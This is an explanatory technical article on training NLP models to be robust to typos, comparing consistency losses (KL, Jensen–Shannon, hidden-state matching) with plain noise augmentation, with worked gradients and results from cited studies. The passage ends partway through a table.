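# Consistency losses between clean and misspelled text: how they work and whether they beat data augmentation

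## What are consistency losses, and what problem do typos pose?

A consistency loss is a term in a model's training objective that penalises differences between the model's behaviour on an input and on an altered copy of it. For text, the altered copy is often the same sentence with typing errors. Training then pushes the model towards the same prediction, or the same internal representation, for both versions. Noise augmentation is an older and simpler remedy for typing errors, which trains the model in the ordinary way on misspelled copies of the training sentences with their labels unchanged. Both methods use the same misspelled copies, but a consistency loss also requires engineers to choose what to compare, how to measure the distance and how much weight to give the term, so it has to beat plain augmentation to be worth the extra work.

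### What one typo does to the input

Before most language models process text, a tokenizer cuts it into pieces, called tokens, from a fixed vocabulary. Each token's number identifies a row in the embedding table, a table of learned vectors, and those vectors are the model's input. Subword tokenizers, the common kind, keep frequent words whole and split rarer strings, including most misspelled words, into fragments.

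Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained fourteen language models that differ only in their tokenizers. Their paper, *TokSuite*, lists how several of the tokenizers split "doctor" and the typo "doctro".

| Tokenizer | "doctor" | "doctro" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, GPT-4o | doctor | doct + ro |
| Llama-3.2 | doctor | do + ct + ro |
| mBERT | doctor | doc + tro |
| Comma | do + ctor | doc + tro |
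| ByT5 (bytes) | d + o + c + t + o + r | d + o + c + t + r + o |

A reader can recognize "doctro" as "doctor", but a model with the GPT-4o tokenizer receives the vectors for "doct" and "ro" instead of the vector for "doctor". Nothing in the tokenizer or the embedding table connects those two vectors to the original one, so the model has to learn any connection in training. A typo can also change every token without increasing the number of tokens. Comma's tokenizer splits each spelling into two tokens, and the two spellings have no tokens in common.

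In *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026) added four typos per ten words to the test sentences for BERT, an older text encoder. The extra pieces made the token sequences almost 30% longer.

Typos can also do harm without fragmentation. When Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in "The number of days in a week is", six of the fourteen models failed, although both words are single tokens. ByT5, which works on bytes, also lost 17% of its clean accuracy on English typos, against an average of 15% for all fourteen models. That difference means little on a test of a few dozen questions, and across all the kinds of noise in the benchmark, ByT5 lost somewhat less than average (18% against 22%).

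The opposite experiment keeps the spelling correct and changes only how the text is split into tokens. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) tests this by splitting prompts into single characters. Models that had only been pretrained could not continue these prompts coherently. Versions further trained to follow instructions did much better, and most of the gain came from the first stage of that training, supervised fine-tuning on example answers. So unfamiliar token splits can hurt performance even without typos, and ordinary training can repair much of the damage without changing the tokenizer.

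### How much accuracy typos still cost

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, built MulTypo, a typo generator that imitates typing. It puts typos in long words more often than short ones, replaces letters with their neighbours on the relevant language's keyboard, and swaps two letters only if different hands type them. On average, human judges found 10 out of 15 of its English sentences natural, against fewer than 5 when the same edits were made without the keyboard rules. The team then added these typos to test items in 12 languages and tested 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. The tasks were inference between sentences, multiple-choice questions, school mathematics and translation.

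One typo per ten words cut the instruction-tuned models' average scores, relative to clean input, by between 3.7% (the largest Gemma) and 9.9% (the smallest). Scores fell most in mathematics, where a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters solved 53.8% of the school problems in four languages at that rate, 42.7% at four typos per ten words and 38.8% at seven. Scores for inference between sentences hardly changed at the lowest rate. The effect also varied by language. At one typo per ten words, the Gemma models scored slightly higher than on clean text in English but 11.9% lower in Russian. Adding more worked examples to the prompt did not narrow the gap between clean and noisy input.

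Instruction tuning didn't either, which seems to conflict with the result in *Broken Tokens?*. Instruction tuning probably teaches a model to handle correctly spelled words that are split into unusual tokens, and wrong letters are a further problem. The models are small by the standards of 2026, and larger models in the Gemma and OLMo families had smaller relative losses, so the figures apply more to models that people fine-tune themselves than to the largest commercial systems.

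Typos do greater damage to a small fine-tuned classifier. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to tell positive from negative film reviews, using clean text. Its accuracy was 92.3% on clean reviews, 87.5% with one typo per ten words, and 73.5% with four. With the same typos, PIXEL, a model that reads text as an image and has no tokenizer, fell only from 85.5% to 82.6% at the highest rate, where it was much more accurate than BERT. But PIXEL was less accurate on clean text and much harder to fine-tune, and the two models differ in more than their input. Changing how the model takes in text is thus one remedy, but it has drawbacks. Noise augmentation and consistency losses keep the tokenizer and change the training.

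### Four edits and two ways of counting them

The literature works with four edits to the letters of a word. Zhao and colleagues illustrate them on Chomsky's nonsense sentence about colorless green ideas, slightly altered:

- **Insertion** adds a letter ("greenm").
- **Deletion** drops one ("Coorless").
- **Substitution** puts another letter in its place ("ideaa").
- **Swap** exchanges two neighbours ("furioulsy").

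Any such edit is a character perturbation if it normally leaves the text's meaning intact. The original is the clean text, and the edited version is its noisy copy. The meaning needs to stay the same because both training methods treat the two versions as equivalent. Namysl, Behnke and Köhler (2020), in *NAT*, assume that a person can still infer the right label if errors affect no more than about 20% of the characters.

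Papers define the noise rate differently, as the share of either words or characters that the noise affects. Zhao and colleagues count typos per word. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) replaces each character with a given probability. At 10% per character, a five-letter word has about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of containing at least one error, compared with about 10% when the rate is per word. Scores at the same stated noise rate are therefore not directly comparable when papers use different units.

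Tao and colleagues report that character noise changes the token sequence four to ten times as much as deleting whole words at the same rate. Part of the difference comes from the tokenizer splitting misspelled words differently, as shown above. The same arithmetic as before must also contribute, since a rate per character affects far more words than the same rate per word.

### The two objectives side by side

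Write $x$ for the clean text, $\tilde{x}$ for its noisy copy and $y$ for the correct label (or, in translation, the correct translation). The task loss $\mathcal{L}_0$ measures how badly the model's output fits the label. For a classifier it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right class. Noise augmentation then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aug}} = \mathcal{L}_0(x, y) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_0(\tilde{x}, y),$$

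where the second term is the noisy task loss and $\alpha$ sets its weight. Training with a consistency loss minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = \mathcal{L}_0(x, y) + \alpha\,D\big(f(x), f(\tilde{x})\big).$$

Here $f$ is whatever the designer wants to keep stable, either a prediction or a hidden representation, and $D$ measures how much its two values differ. For predictions, $D$ is commonly the KL divergence, an asymmetric measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, which is zero when they are equal. Namysl and colleagues write both objectives in this form for named entity recognition, the task of finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text.

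The second term of the second objective does not include the label $y$, so the model learns from the label only on the clean text. On the noisy copy, it is trained only to match its own output on the clean text.

Because the consistency loss doesn't use the label $y$, it doesn't correct a mistake that the model makes on both the clean text and the noisy copy. Suppose a classifier gives the same prediction for both, with a probability of 20% on the right class. The noisy task loss is −ln 0.2, about 1.61, and pulls the noisy prediction towards the right answer. The consistency loss is zero because the two predictions agree. It would also be zero for a model that gave the same output for every text, and only the task loss on clean text rules that model out. However, the consistency loss can use unlabelled text, which the noisy task loss cannot.

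The second objective aims for invariance, meaning that an output or representation stays the same under a given set of perturbations. Researchers can measure how far a model is from invariance without training it to be invariant. Tao and colleagues did this for 18 large language models by comparing each model's prediction of the next token after a clean text and after its noisy copy. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure related to the KL divergence. This is close to the quantity that a consistency loss would reduce.

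Noise augmentation, or training on noisy text, is a strong and long-established alternative to consistency losses. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Belinkov and Bisk found that translation systems failed on moderately noisy text that people read without difficulty, and they tested noise augmentation as one of two remedies. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reported that training on the right kind and amount of artificial noise also helps systems handle the errors people really make, with little loss of translation quality on clean text.

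### The origin in image recognition

The second objective comes from computer vision. *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2016) reported that image networks could give very different outputs for pictures that look identical. A classifier's score for "fox" was 27% in one video frame and 63% in a neighbouring one. In the network's feature space, a compressed copy of a photograph could be as far from the original as a different picture was.

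Their remedy, stability training, adds a penalty on the distance between the network's outputs for an image and for a perturbed copy. They made the copy by adding Gaussian noise, a small random number drawn independently for every pixel and redrawn at each training step. For feature vectors, they penalised the Euclidean distance. For class predictions, they named the KL divergence, but the formula they print is the cross-entropy, which does not reach zero when two uncertain predictions agree. To save computing time, they first trained the network normally, then added the penalty during fine-tuning and adjusted only the last layers.

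They tested three tasks, all with distortions that the network had not met in training, namely JPEG compression, shrinking to a thumbnail and cropping:

- In the detection of near-duplicates, the share of compressed copies that the system found rose by 3 percentage points at a precision of 98%.
- In ranking images by similarity, the score on compressed images rose from 7,286 to 7,360.
- In classification on ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, accuracy under heavy compression rose from 61.1% to 67.9%, while accuracy on clean images stayed level (77.8% and 77.9%).

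Zheng and colleagues deliberately did not apply the task loss to noisy copies. When they trained the ranking network on noisy images in the ordinary way, its score dropped from 7,312 to 6,300 with moderate noise and to 5,065 with stronger noise. They call this underfitting, meaning that the network no longer learned the task itself well. This supports using the consistency loss, but the evidence is limited to one task and two strengths of a noise that blurs every pixel. The three results in the list also compare stability training with a network trained without noise, not with one trained on noisy images.

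Text also breaks an assumption of stability training, which asks for similar outputs when two inputs are close together. Adding a little pixel noise to an image keeps it close to the original, but a letter can't be changed by such a small amount. Namysl and colleagues, who applied stability training to labelling tasks, point out that one could add noise to the word vectors instead, but that nobody has a good intuition for what this does to the meaning. They edited characters for this reason. "Doctor" and "doctro" look similar, but a subword model may start with quite unrelated vectors for them.

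### Replacing the noisy task loss or adding to it

Some experiments on consistency losses replace the task loss on noisy text with a consistency loss, while others keep that task loss and add the consistency loss to it. Summaries of the literature often treat these two designs as one.

| Training | Task loss on clean text | Noisy task loss | Consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | yes | no | no |
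| Noise augmentation | yes | yes | no |
| Replacing (stability training) | yes | no | yes |
| Adding | yes | yes | yes |

Replacing the task loss on misspelled text with a consistency loss compares two training targets, the true label and the model's own output on the clean text. Adding a consistency loss to the task losses on both texts tests whether agreement between the two outputs still teaches the model anything once it has the true label for both. A consistency loss could well be worse than the true label as a replacement but still help as an addition. A large effect is harder to find when the loss is added, because the two task losses already pull both predictions towards the same label, which leaves a smaller gap for the consistency loss to close.

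Both designs should be compared with noise augmentation that uses the same kind and amount of noise. An improvement over training only on clean text does not answer either question, because the improvement may come from the noisy training data alone.

Namysl and colleagues used the replacing design, noting in a footnote that the two objectives could work together but leaving that to future work. *Towards Robust and Generalizable Training* (2023), a study of slot filling (picking out items such as a city or a date from a user's request), used the adding design, combining several kinds of augmentation with three consistency strategies. Two of the strategies, which match outputs and representations, could not be used with augmentations that insert, delete or substitute whole words, because these change the number of tokens, as a typo also can.

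## How does a loss on the model's predictions work?

A consistency loss is easiest to follow in a classifier, which makes one prediction per text even if a typo adds tokens. The network computes a score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Below, $p$ is the list of probabilities for the clean text, and $q$ is the list for the noisy copy. The correct label $y$ is a one-hot vector, with a 1 for the right class and a 0 for the others.

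### One training step

Each step of stability training starts by sampling a noisy copy of each sentence in the batch. To make the copy, Namysl and colleagues put an empty symbol before, between and after the letters of each word, then draw a replacement for every letter and empty symbol. Usually the replacement is the same as the original. Changing an empty symbol to a letter is an insertion, changing a letter to an empty symbol is a deletion, and changing a letter to another letter is a substitution. Their training noise makes the three kinds of edit equally likely.

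The model then processes both versions with the same parameters, which gives $p$ and $q$. The training program computes the task loss from $p$ and $y$. It also computes the divergence between $p$ and $q$, multiplies it by the weight $\alpha$, and adds the result to the task loss. It then computes the gradient of this sum, which gives how fast the sum rises as each parameter increases, and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction.

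The two predictions can differ even when the spelling is the same. Many networks train with dropout, which switches off random units in each pass, so a consistency loss also penalises the differences this causes. Penalising these differences can have a large effect. *R-Drop* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) ran every sentence through the model twice, unchanged, applied the task loss to both passes and penalised the KL divergence between the two predictions. On eight small translation tasks, the average BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, rose from 32.44 to 34.68.

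Gao, He and colleagues (2022), in *Bi-SimCut*, compared R-Drop with their own method, SimCut, which penalises divergence between the model's predictions for a sentence pair and for a copy with randomly blanked-out tokens. From German to English, standard training scored 34.99, R-Drop 37.30 and SimCut 37.81. R-Drop, which never alters the text, therefore achieved about four fifths of SimCut's gain. When an experiment compares a consistency loss with noise augmentation, a gain that seems to come from handling typos could come from dropout instead. A control run with two identical copies of the text would show how much of the gain is due to dropout.

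### Four measures of the difference

The KL divergence from the clean prediction to the noisy one is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The clean probabilities are the weights in this sum, so the penalty is largest when a class that is likely on the clean text gets almost no probability on the noisy text. In the other direction, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, the noisy probabilities are the weights, and the penalty is largest when a class that is likely on the noisy text gets almost no probability on the clean text.

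The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both predictions with their average $m = (p+q)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m).$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69, so one badly garbled copy cannot dominate a batch, whereas the KL divergence can grow without limit in either direction.

A simpler measure is the sum of squared differences between the two sets of logits, $\sum_i (z_i - \tilde z_i)^2$, without the softmax. It counts every class equally, however improbable, so it can be large when the probabilities hardly differ. It also changes if all the logits in one set rise by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The values in the table exclude that effect because each set of logits is first shifted to an average of zero.

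| Clean $p$ | Noisy $q$ | KL(p‖q) | KL(q‖p) | JS | Squared logit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | 0.184 | 0.192 | 0.046 | 1.05 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.99, 0.01) | 1.614 | 0.637 | 0.193 | 10.56 |
| (0.999, 0.001) | (0.99999, 0.00001) | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 10.61 |

When the clean prediction is undecided and the noisy one is nearly certain, KL(p‖q) is two and a half times as large as KL(q‖p), because a class with half the probability in the clean prediction has almost none in the noisy one. In the last row, the two predictions are nearly identical, but the squared logit distance is as large as in the row above.

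Namysl and colleagues use KL(p‖q), with the clean prediction first, as do Gao and colleagues. Liang and colleagues average the two directions, which makes sense because neither of their copies is the clean one. When the model predicts a number instead of a class, they use the squared difference between the two outputs.

### How the two losses move the noisy prediction

The gradient on the noisy copy's logits shows how each loss would change $q$. If $\tilde z_k$ is the logit of class $k$, the softmax gives

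$$\ln q_i = \tilde z_i - \ln\sum_j e^{\tilde z_j}, \qquad \frac{\partial \ln q_i}{\partial \tilde z_k} = \delta_{ik} - q_k,$$

where $\delta_{ik}$ is 1 if $i = k$ and 0 otherwise. The noisy task loss is $-\sum_i y_i \ln q_i$, and since the entries of $y$ add up to 1, its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \tilde z_k}\Big(-\sum_i y_i \ln q_i\Big) = q_k - y_k.$$

KL(p‖q) is $\sum_i p_i\ln p_i - \sum_i p_i \ln q_i$. If $p$ is a fixed target, the first sum is a constant and the second has the same form as the task loss, with $p$ in the place of $y$. Its gradient is therefore

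$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}{\partial \tilde z_k} = q_k - p_k.$$

Zheng and colleagues call their loss KL divergence, but the formula they print is cross-entropy, which is this second sum alone. With a fixed target, it has the same gradient as KL divergence.

If the clean prediction is one-hot and correct, then $p = y$ and the two losses and their gradients are identical. Otherwise the gradients differ by $p - y$, which is the error of the clean prediction and does not depend on the noisy copy. When the model classifies a sentence correctly with 99% confidence, this difference is at most 0.01 for any class. A network that has fitted most of its training set classifies most sentences about this well, so replacing the label with the clean prediction should change little on them. Any large difference between the two methods has to come from sentences that the model classifies wrongly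 or with low confidence, or from early in training.

Suppose the first of three classes is correct and the noisy prediction is $q = (0.4, 0.4, 0.2)$. The last column of the next table shows $q$ after one gradient descent step of size 1, applied directly to the logits.

| Loss on the noisy copy | Value | Gradient | $q$ after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy task loss | 0.916 | (−0.6, 0.4, 0.2) | (0.63, 0.23, 0.14) |
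| KL, with $p$ = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.184 | (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.52, 0.31, 0.17) |
| KL, with $p$ = (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | 0.088 | (0.1, −0.2, 0.1) | (0.35, 0.47, 0.18) |

With $p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$, both losses raise the probability of the correct class. The gradient of the KL divergence is exactly half that of the noisy task loss, because this $p$ happens to lie midway between $q$ and $y$. At this point, the consistency loss therefore has the same effect as noise augmentation at half the weight. But it has no further effect once $q$ reaches $p$, while the noisy task loss keeps raising the probability of the correct class towards 1.

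The clean prediction also contains information that the label lacks. A one-hot label treats the two wrong classes alike, but the clean prediction gives one of them twice the probability of the other. Park, Kim and Kang (2021), in *Consistency Training with Virtual Adversarial Discrete Perturbation*, list this richer signal as an advantage of consistency training over adding altered copies to the training set. It helps only if the clean prediction's ranking of the wrong classes is worth learning.

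### When the clean prediction is wrong

In the last row of the table, the clean prediction wrongly favours the second class. The noisy prediction was split between the first two classes, and the consistency loss moves it towards the second, cutting the probability of the correct class from 0.40 to 0.35. This wrong-teacher problem comes with any form of self-teaching, in which the model's output on the clean text is the target for its output on the noisy copy.

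On labelled text the problem is usually temporary. The task loss on the clean text has the gradient $p - y = (-0.7, 0.6, 0.1)$, which pushes the prediction strongly towards the right class. As $p$ improves, the target for the noisy copy improves too. The problem persists only for sentences that the model never learns to classify correctly.

In the adding design, the label also acts on the noisy copy directly. If the noisy task loss has weight $\alpha$ and the consistency loss weight $\beta$, their joint gradient is

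$$\alpha(q-y) + \beta(q-p) = (\alpha+\beta)\,(q - t), \qquad t = \frac{\alpha y + \beta p}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

For the noisy copy, this is the same as noise augmentation with a softened label $t$ and a larger weight. With equal weights, the teacher's wrong prediction in the example gives $t = (0.65, 0.3, 0.05)$, which still favours the correct class. Adding a consistency loss raises the total weight of the noisy copies, so a fair test should check whether plain augmentation improves with the same increase.

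When the label is wrong, the model's prediction on the clean text can be the better target. *Consistency Regularization Can Improve Robustness to Label Noise* (2021) describes an experiment on an image collection with wrong labels on 40% of the training examples. Accuracy was 74.1% when the loss included a consistency term only for the mislabelled examples, 72.9% when it did so only for the correctly labelled ones, and 74.7% when it did so for both. Real data sets rarely contain so many errors, so the advantage would normally be smaller.

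### Holding the clean prediction still

The derivation above treated $p$ as a fixed target. In practice, this requires a stop-gradient instruction, which makes the program ignore how the loss depends on the clean prediction. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) use it in *Virtual Adversarial Training* and call the model's current prediction a "virtual" label. The clean prediction still changes during training because both predictions come from the same parameters, but the consistency loss no longer pulls it directly towards the noisy prediction.

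Without stop-gradient, the loss also has a gradient on the clean logits $z_k$:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}{\partial z_k} = p_k\left(\ln\frac{p_k}{q_k} - \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\right).$$

For $p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$ and $q = (0.4, 0.4, 0.2)$, the clean-side gradient of the KL divergence is (0.263, −0.175, −0.088). A step against it lowers the logit of the correct class and raises the other two, so the clean prediction becomes less confident. The task loss on the clean text has the opposite effect, with a gradient of (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). At $\alpha = 1$ the consistency loss cancels almost 88% of the task gradient, and above about $\alpha = 1.14$ the combined gradient changes direction. The choice between KL divergence and cross-entropy also matters here, because the clean-side gradient of the cross-entropy for the same $p$ and $q$ is (−0.049, −0.014, 0.062), which makes the clean prediction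 slightly more confident.

Letting both the clean and the noisy prediction move can help. With the wrong teacher, $p = (0.3, 0.6, 0.1)$, the clean-side gradient of the KL divergence is (−0.113, 0.191, −0.078). A step against this gradient moves the clean prediction towards the noisy one, which was less wrong, and so towards the correct class.

The experiments don't agree on which is better. Gao and colleagues tested the choice directly in translation between English and German:

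| Method and direction | Clean side fixed | Both sides move |
|---|---|---|
| SimCut, English to German | 30.29 | 30.98 |
| SimCut, German to English | 36.91 | 37.81 |
| Virtual adversarial training, English to German | 29.45 | 29.69 |
| Virtual adversarial training, German to English | 35.52 | 36.26 |

The BLEU score was higher in all four cases when gradients passed through both sides. However, these results come from single models and ordinary test sentences, and the noise was in the embeddings rather than the spelling. *Augmentation-induced Consistency Regularization for Classification* (2022), by contrast, claims that training without stop-gradient gives poor, collapsed solutions. *Non-Iterative Scribble-Supervised Learning with Pacing Pseudo-Masks for Medical Image Segmentation* (2022) leaves stop-gradient out and reports that the choice affects results considerably. For typos, there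 is an argument for fixing the clean side, since clean text is normally easier for the model and its prediction more reliable. But the translation results are a good reason to test both versions.

### Why the outputs do not become constant

A model that gives every text the same output has a consistency loss of zero. This is the lowest possible value because none of the four measures can be negative, as *Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) notes for the KL divergence. Stop-gradient does not remove this solution, because the gradient $q - p$ is zero when $p$ and $q$ are equal, so the consistency loss does not move the model away from it.

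The task loss on clean text discourages the model from giving the same output for every input. With three equally common classes, the best constant output assigns a probability of one third to each class, and its average task loss is ln 3, about 1.10. A model can only get below that by making its output depend on the text. In the first worked example, the clean task loss is −ln 0.7, or about 0.357.

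This protection depends on the weight of the consistency loss. If every sentence were like that example, the total loss would be $0.357 + 0.184\alpha$, which exceeds the constant model's 1.10 once $\alpha$ is above about 4. Training can normally reduce the loss further by bringing $q$ closer to $p$ while keeping $p$ accurate than by ignoring the text. But a very large weight favours uninformative predictions, and Gao and colleagues found a weight of 5 too strong for SimCut. Their models and those of Liang and colleagues trained well with gradients through both predictions, so stop-gradient is evidently not necessary to prevent collapse when a task loss is present.

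### Training on text without labels

*Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2019) uses unlabelled text as well. Each training step applies the task loss to a small labelled batch and the consistency loss to a larger unlabelled one, with a fixed copy of the model's parameters producing the targets. The noisy versions were paraphrases made by translating English text into French and back. With only 20 labelled film reviews, the method classified reviews as positive or negative with an error rate of 4.2%, lower than the best earlier model trained on 25,000 labelled reviews.

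Their explanation treats texts as points in a network and links two points if the noise can turn one into the other. Ordinary augmentation spreads a label only to the direct neighbours of a labelled text. A consistency loss on unlabelled text can spread it through the links to every text in the same connected group. If there are $k$ equally common groups and $m$ labelled examples, the chance that a new text falls in a group with no labelled examples is $(1 - 1/k)^m$. With 20 labelled examples, this is 12% for 10 groups and 98% for 1,000.

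Typos connect different sentences much less often than paraphrases do. A misspelled sentence is connected to its clean original and to other misspellings of it, but hardly ever to a different sentence, so there are nearly as many groups as sentences. This theory therefore gives little reason to expect that a few labels will spread to the rest of the data under character perturbations. Unlabelled text can still provide many more words and contexts in which the model learns to treat a misspelling like the correct form.

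The benefit also shrinks as the number of labels grows. Park and colleagues compared the paraphrase method of Xie and colleagues with BERT trained only on labelled news articles. With 10 labels per topic, the paraphrase method raised accuracy from 79.4% to 83.8%. With 2,500 labels per topic, accuracy was 91.6% for both.

The wrong-teacher problem is more serious here, because no label corrects the clean prediction on an unlabelled sentence. Miyato and colleagues justify the virtual label on the grounds that the prediction should be close to the truth when there are many labelled examples. That justification is weakest when there are few labels, which is when unlabelled text is most attractive. Xie and colleagues skip examples on which the model's highest probability is below a threshold, set at 0.8 for two image collections and 0.5 for a third. The wrong prediction (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) would be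 skipped at 0.8 but kept at 0.5. They also sharpen the target by raising each probability to a power and rescaling the results to add up to 1. With their setting, the same wrong prediction becomes (0.15, 0.84, 0.01), which makes the mistake more confident. Sharpening helps if the model's most probable class is usually right, but otherwise it works against the correct class.

### Predictions for every word or token

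Named entity recognition needs a label for each word, so Namysl and colleagues compute the KL divergence for each word and add up the results. This works because a misspelled word keeps its place in the sentence. Their models choose the final labels with a conditional random field, an extra layer that takes neighbouring labels into account. The consistency loss acts on the logits before that layer, so it stabilises each word's label scores but does not directly stabilise the final label sequence.

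Translation looks harder, since a typo can change the number of source tokens. But the decoder, the part of the model that writes the translation, predicts one target token at a time, and in training it receives the correct translation up to that point, the reference prefix. For target position $j$, the two predictions are

$$p_j = P(\cdot \mid x, y_{<j}), \qquad q_j = P(\cdot \mid \tilde x, y_{<j}).$$

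Both $p_j$ and $q_j$ are distributions over the same vocabulary, for the same position and after the same prefix. The loss is the sum or average of $\mathrm{KL}(p_j\,\|\,q_j)$ over all positions, and it never requires matching source tokens. Matching is difficult only for losses on hidden states. In SimCut, the altered copy has blanks in the reference prefix as well as in the source, so SimCut trains the model to handle gaps in both.

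When the model is in use, the decoder continues from its own output rather than from a reference translation, so if a typo changes the third word, every later word is predicted from a different prefix. The divergence between the distributions over whole translations of the clean and misspelled text is an average over prefixes that the model generates from the clean text, but the training loss uses prefixes from the reference instead. A small loss at every position therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will produce the same translation. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*, use a similar approximation when they train models that answer questions about images to be robust to reworded prompts. They want the final answers to agree but penalise a KL divergence at each token, which they describe as a practical substitute that does not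 strictly bound the difference between answers.

### The cost of a second pass

A consistency loss needs predictions for two versions of every sentence. Zheng and colleagues point out that this doubles the batch in the forward pass, the computation from input to prediction. The fair comparison is with noise augmentation, which takes the same amount of compute if it trains on both versions. The table lists the number of forward passes per sentence and the number of backward passes, which compute the gradients and usually take more compute.

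| Training | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 1 | 1 |
| Noise augmentation, either the clean or a noisy version at each step | 1 | 1 |
| Noise augmentation, both versions | 2 | 2 |
| Consistency loss, replacing or adding | 2 | 2 |
| Consistency loss on unlabelled text, with stop-gradient | 2 | 1 |

Computing the divergence adds little compute beyond running the model on both the clean and misspelled versions. On labelled text, stop-gradient doesn't remove a backward pass, because the task loss still requires one for the clean version. Augmentation that draws a single version of each sentence uses about half as much compute per step, so the model could train for about twice as many steps with the same total compute.

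Searching for the most damaging noise takes more computation than sampling noise at random. Virtual adversarial training finds the small change to the input that alters the prediction most, which brings the total to three backward passes. On handwritten digits with 100 labels, the error rate was 1.36% with this noise and 6.81% with random noise of the same size. The method relies on continuous inputs, so Park and colleagues adapted it to text by choosing replacement tokens. While the copy is still identical to the original, the consistency loss has no gradient with which to find the most harmful replacement. They create one by first sharpening the clean prediction.

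Consistency losses can also take longer to converge. In the German-to-English experiments of Gao and colleagues, ordinary training reached its best validation score, 35.17, after 150 minutes on one graphics processor and then got worse. SimCut had scored 34.93 by then but was still improving after 1,500 minutes, when it reached 38.10, so a short training run would have made the worse method look better. Zheng and colleagues report that fine-tuning only the last layers worked as well as using the loss on the whole network from the start. This shortcut is probably less suitable for typos, because the damage begins in the embedding table and the last layers can only use what the earlier ones have preserved.

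## How can hidden representations be matched when a typo changes the tokens?

Each layer of a language model produces one vector per token, called a hidden state. A consistency loss on hidden states needs a rule for pairing those of the clean text with those of the misspelled text.

With the GPT-4o tokenizer, "the doctor left" becomes three tokens and "the doctro left" becomes four (the, doct, ro, left). Comparing them by position would pair "doctor" with "doct" and "left" with "ro", and the last token would be left unmatched. In a longer sentence, every later word would be mismatched too. Even when the number of tokens stays the same, as with Comma's tokenizer, the paired pieces may be unrelated.

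### Three units that can be compared

The simplest solution is pooling, which reduces all the token vectors of a sentence to one. Mean pooling averages them, and the loss is the squared distance between the two averages:

$$D = \Big\|\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} h_j - \frac{1}{\tilde L}\sum_{j=1}^{\tilde L} \tilde h_j\Big\|^2.$$

Here $h_j$ and $\tilde h_j$ are the hidden states of the clean text and the noisy copy, which have $L$ and $\tilde L$ tokens. This loss compares only the averages, so it doesn't force individual vectors to match. For example, two tokens with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same average as two tokens that both have (0.5, 0.5), so the loss would be zero even though none of the vectors match. This is harmless for a classifier that uses only the average, but it is a problem for a model that labels each word.

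Aligning by word, as Namysl and colleagues do for predictions, keeps more detail. For hidden states, one can average the states of each word's pieces and sum the squared distances between the averages for corresponding words. This loss does not constrain how information is divided among a word's pieces, and it fails when a typo adds or removes a space.

A third option compares words before the model uses any context. The loss pulls the embedding of a misspelling towards that of the correct word. It does not constrain the later layers, and it cannot repair a typo that produces another real word, because "weak" has the same embedding whether the writer meant "weak" or "week".

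One method from machine translation avoids pairing vectors. A second network learns to distinguish the encoder's states for clean text from those for noisy text, while the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable.

### Pulling a misspelling towards the correct word

*Misspelling Oblivious Word Embeddings* (Edizel, Ferreira and colleagues, 2019) starts from FastText, which learns word vectors by predicting neighbouring words. FastText adds up vectors for short letter sequences, such as "ban", "ana" and "nana" in "banana", so it can produce a vector even for a misspelling that wasn't in its training data. But a typo in the most informative part of a word can still move the vector far from that of the correct spelling.

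Their method adds a spelling loss. For a misspelling $m$ and a word $w$, the score $s(m, w)$ is the dot product of the summed letter-sequence vectors of $m$ with the vector of $w$. The loss for the correct word $e$ and a few random words $n$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{spell}} = \sum_{(m,e)}\Big[\ln\big(1+e^{-s(m,e)}\big) + \sum_{n}\ln\big(1+e^{s(m,n)}\big)\Big].$$

The first term falls as the misspelling's score with the correct word rises, and the second falls as its scores with the random words drop. The full objective weights the FastText loss by $1-\alpha$ and the spelling loss by $\alpha$, after scaling the spelling loss to account for the two data sets' different sizes. The team trained on Wikipedia and about 20 million artificial misspellings, generated from corrections people make to their own search queries.

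As $\alpha$ rose, the correct word appeared more often among the nearest neighbours of its misspelling, but the vectors became worse at semantic analogies such as "Athens is to Greece as Berlin is to Germany". Only the FastText loss trains the vectors on those relationships, and a larger $\alpha$ gives that loss less weight.

The researchers also trained a part-of-speech tagger on the vectors, with and without misspellings in the tagger's own training text, so the spelling loss can be compared with noise augmentation. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall.

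| Tagger's training text | Test text | FastText | Spelling loss, α = 0.05 | Spelling loss, α = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 94.3 | 94.3 | 90.9 |
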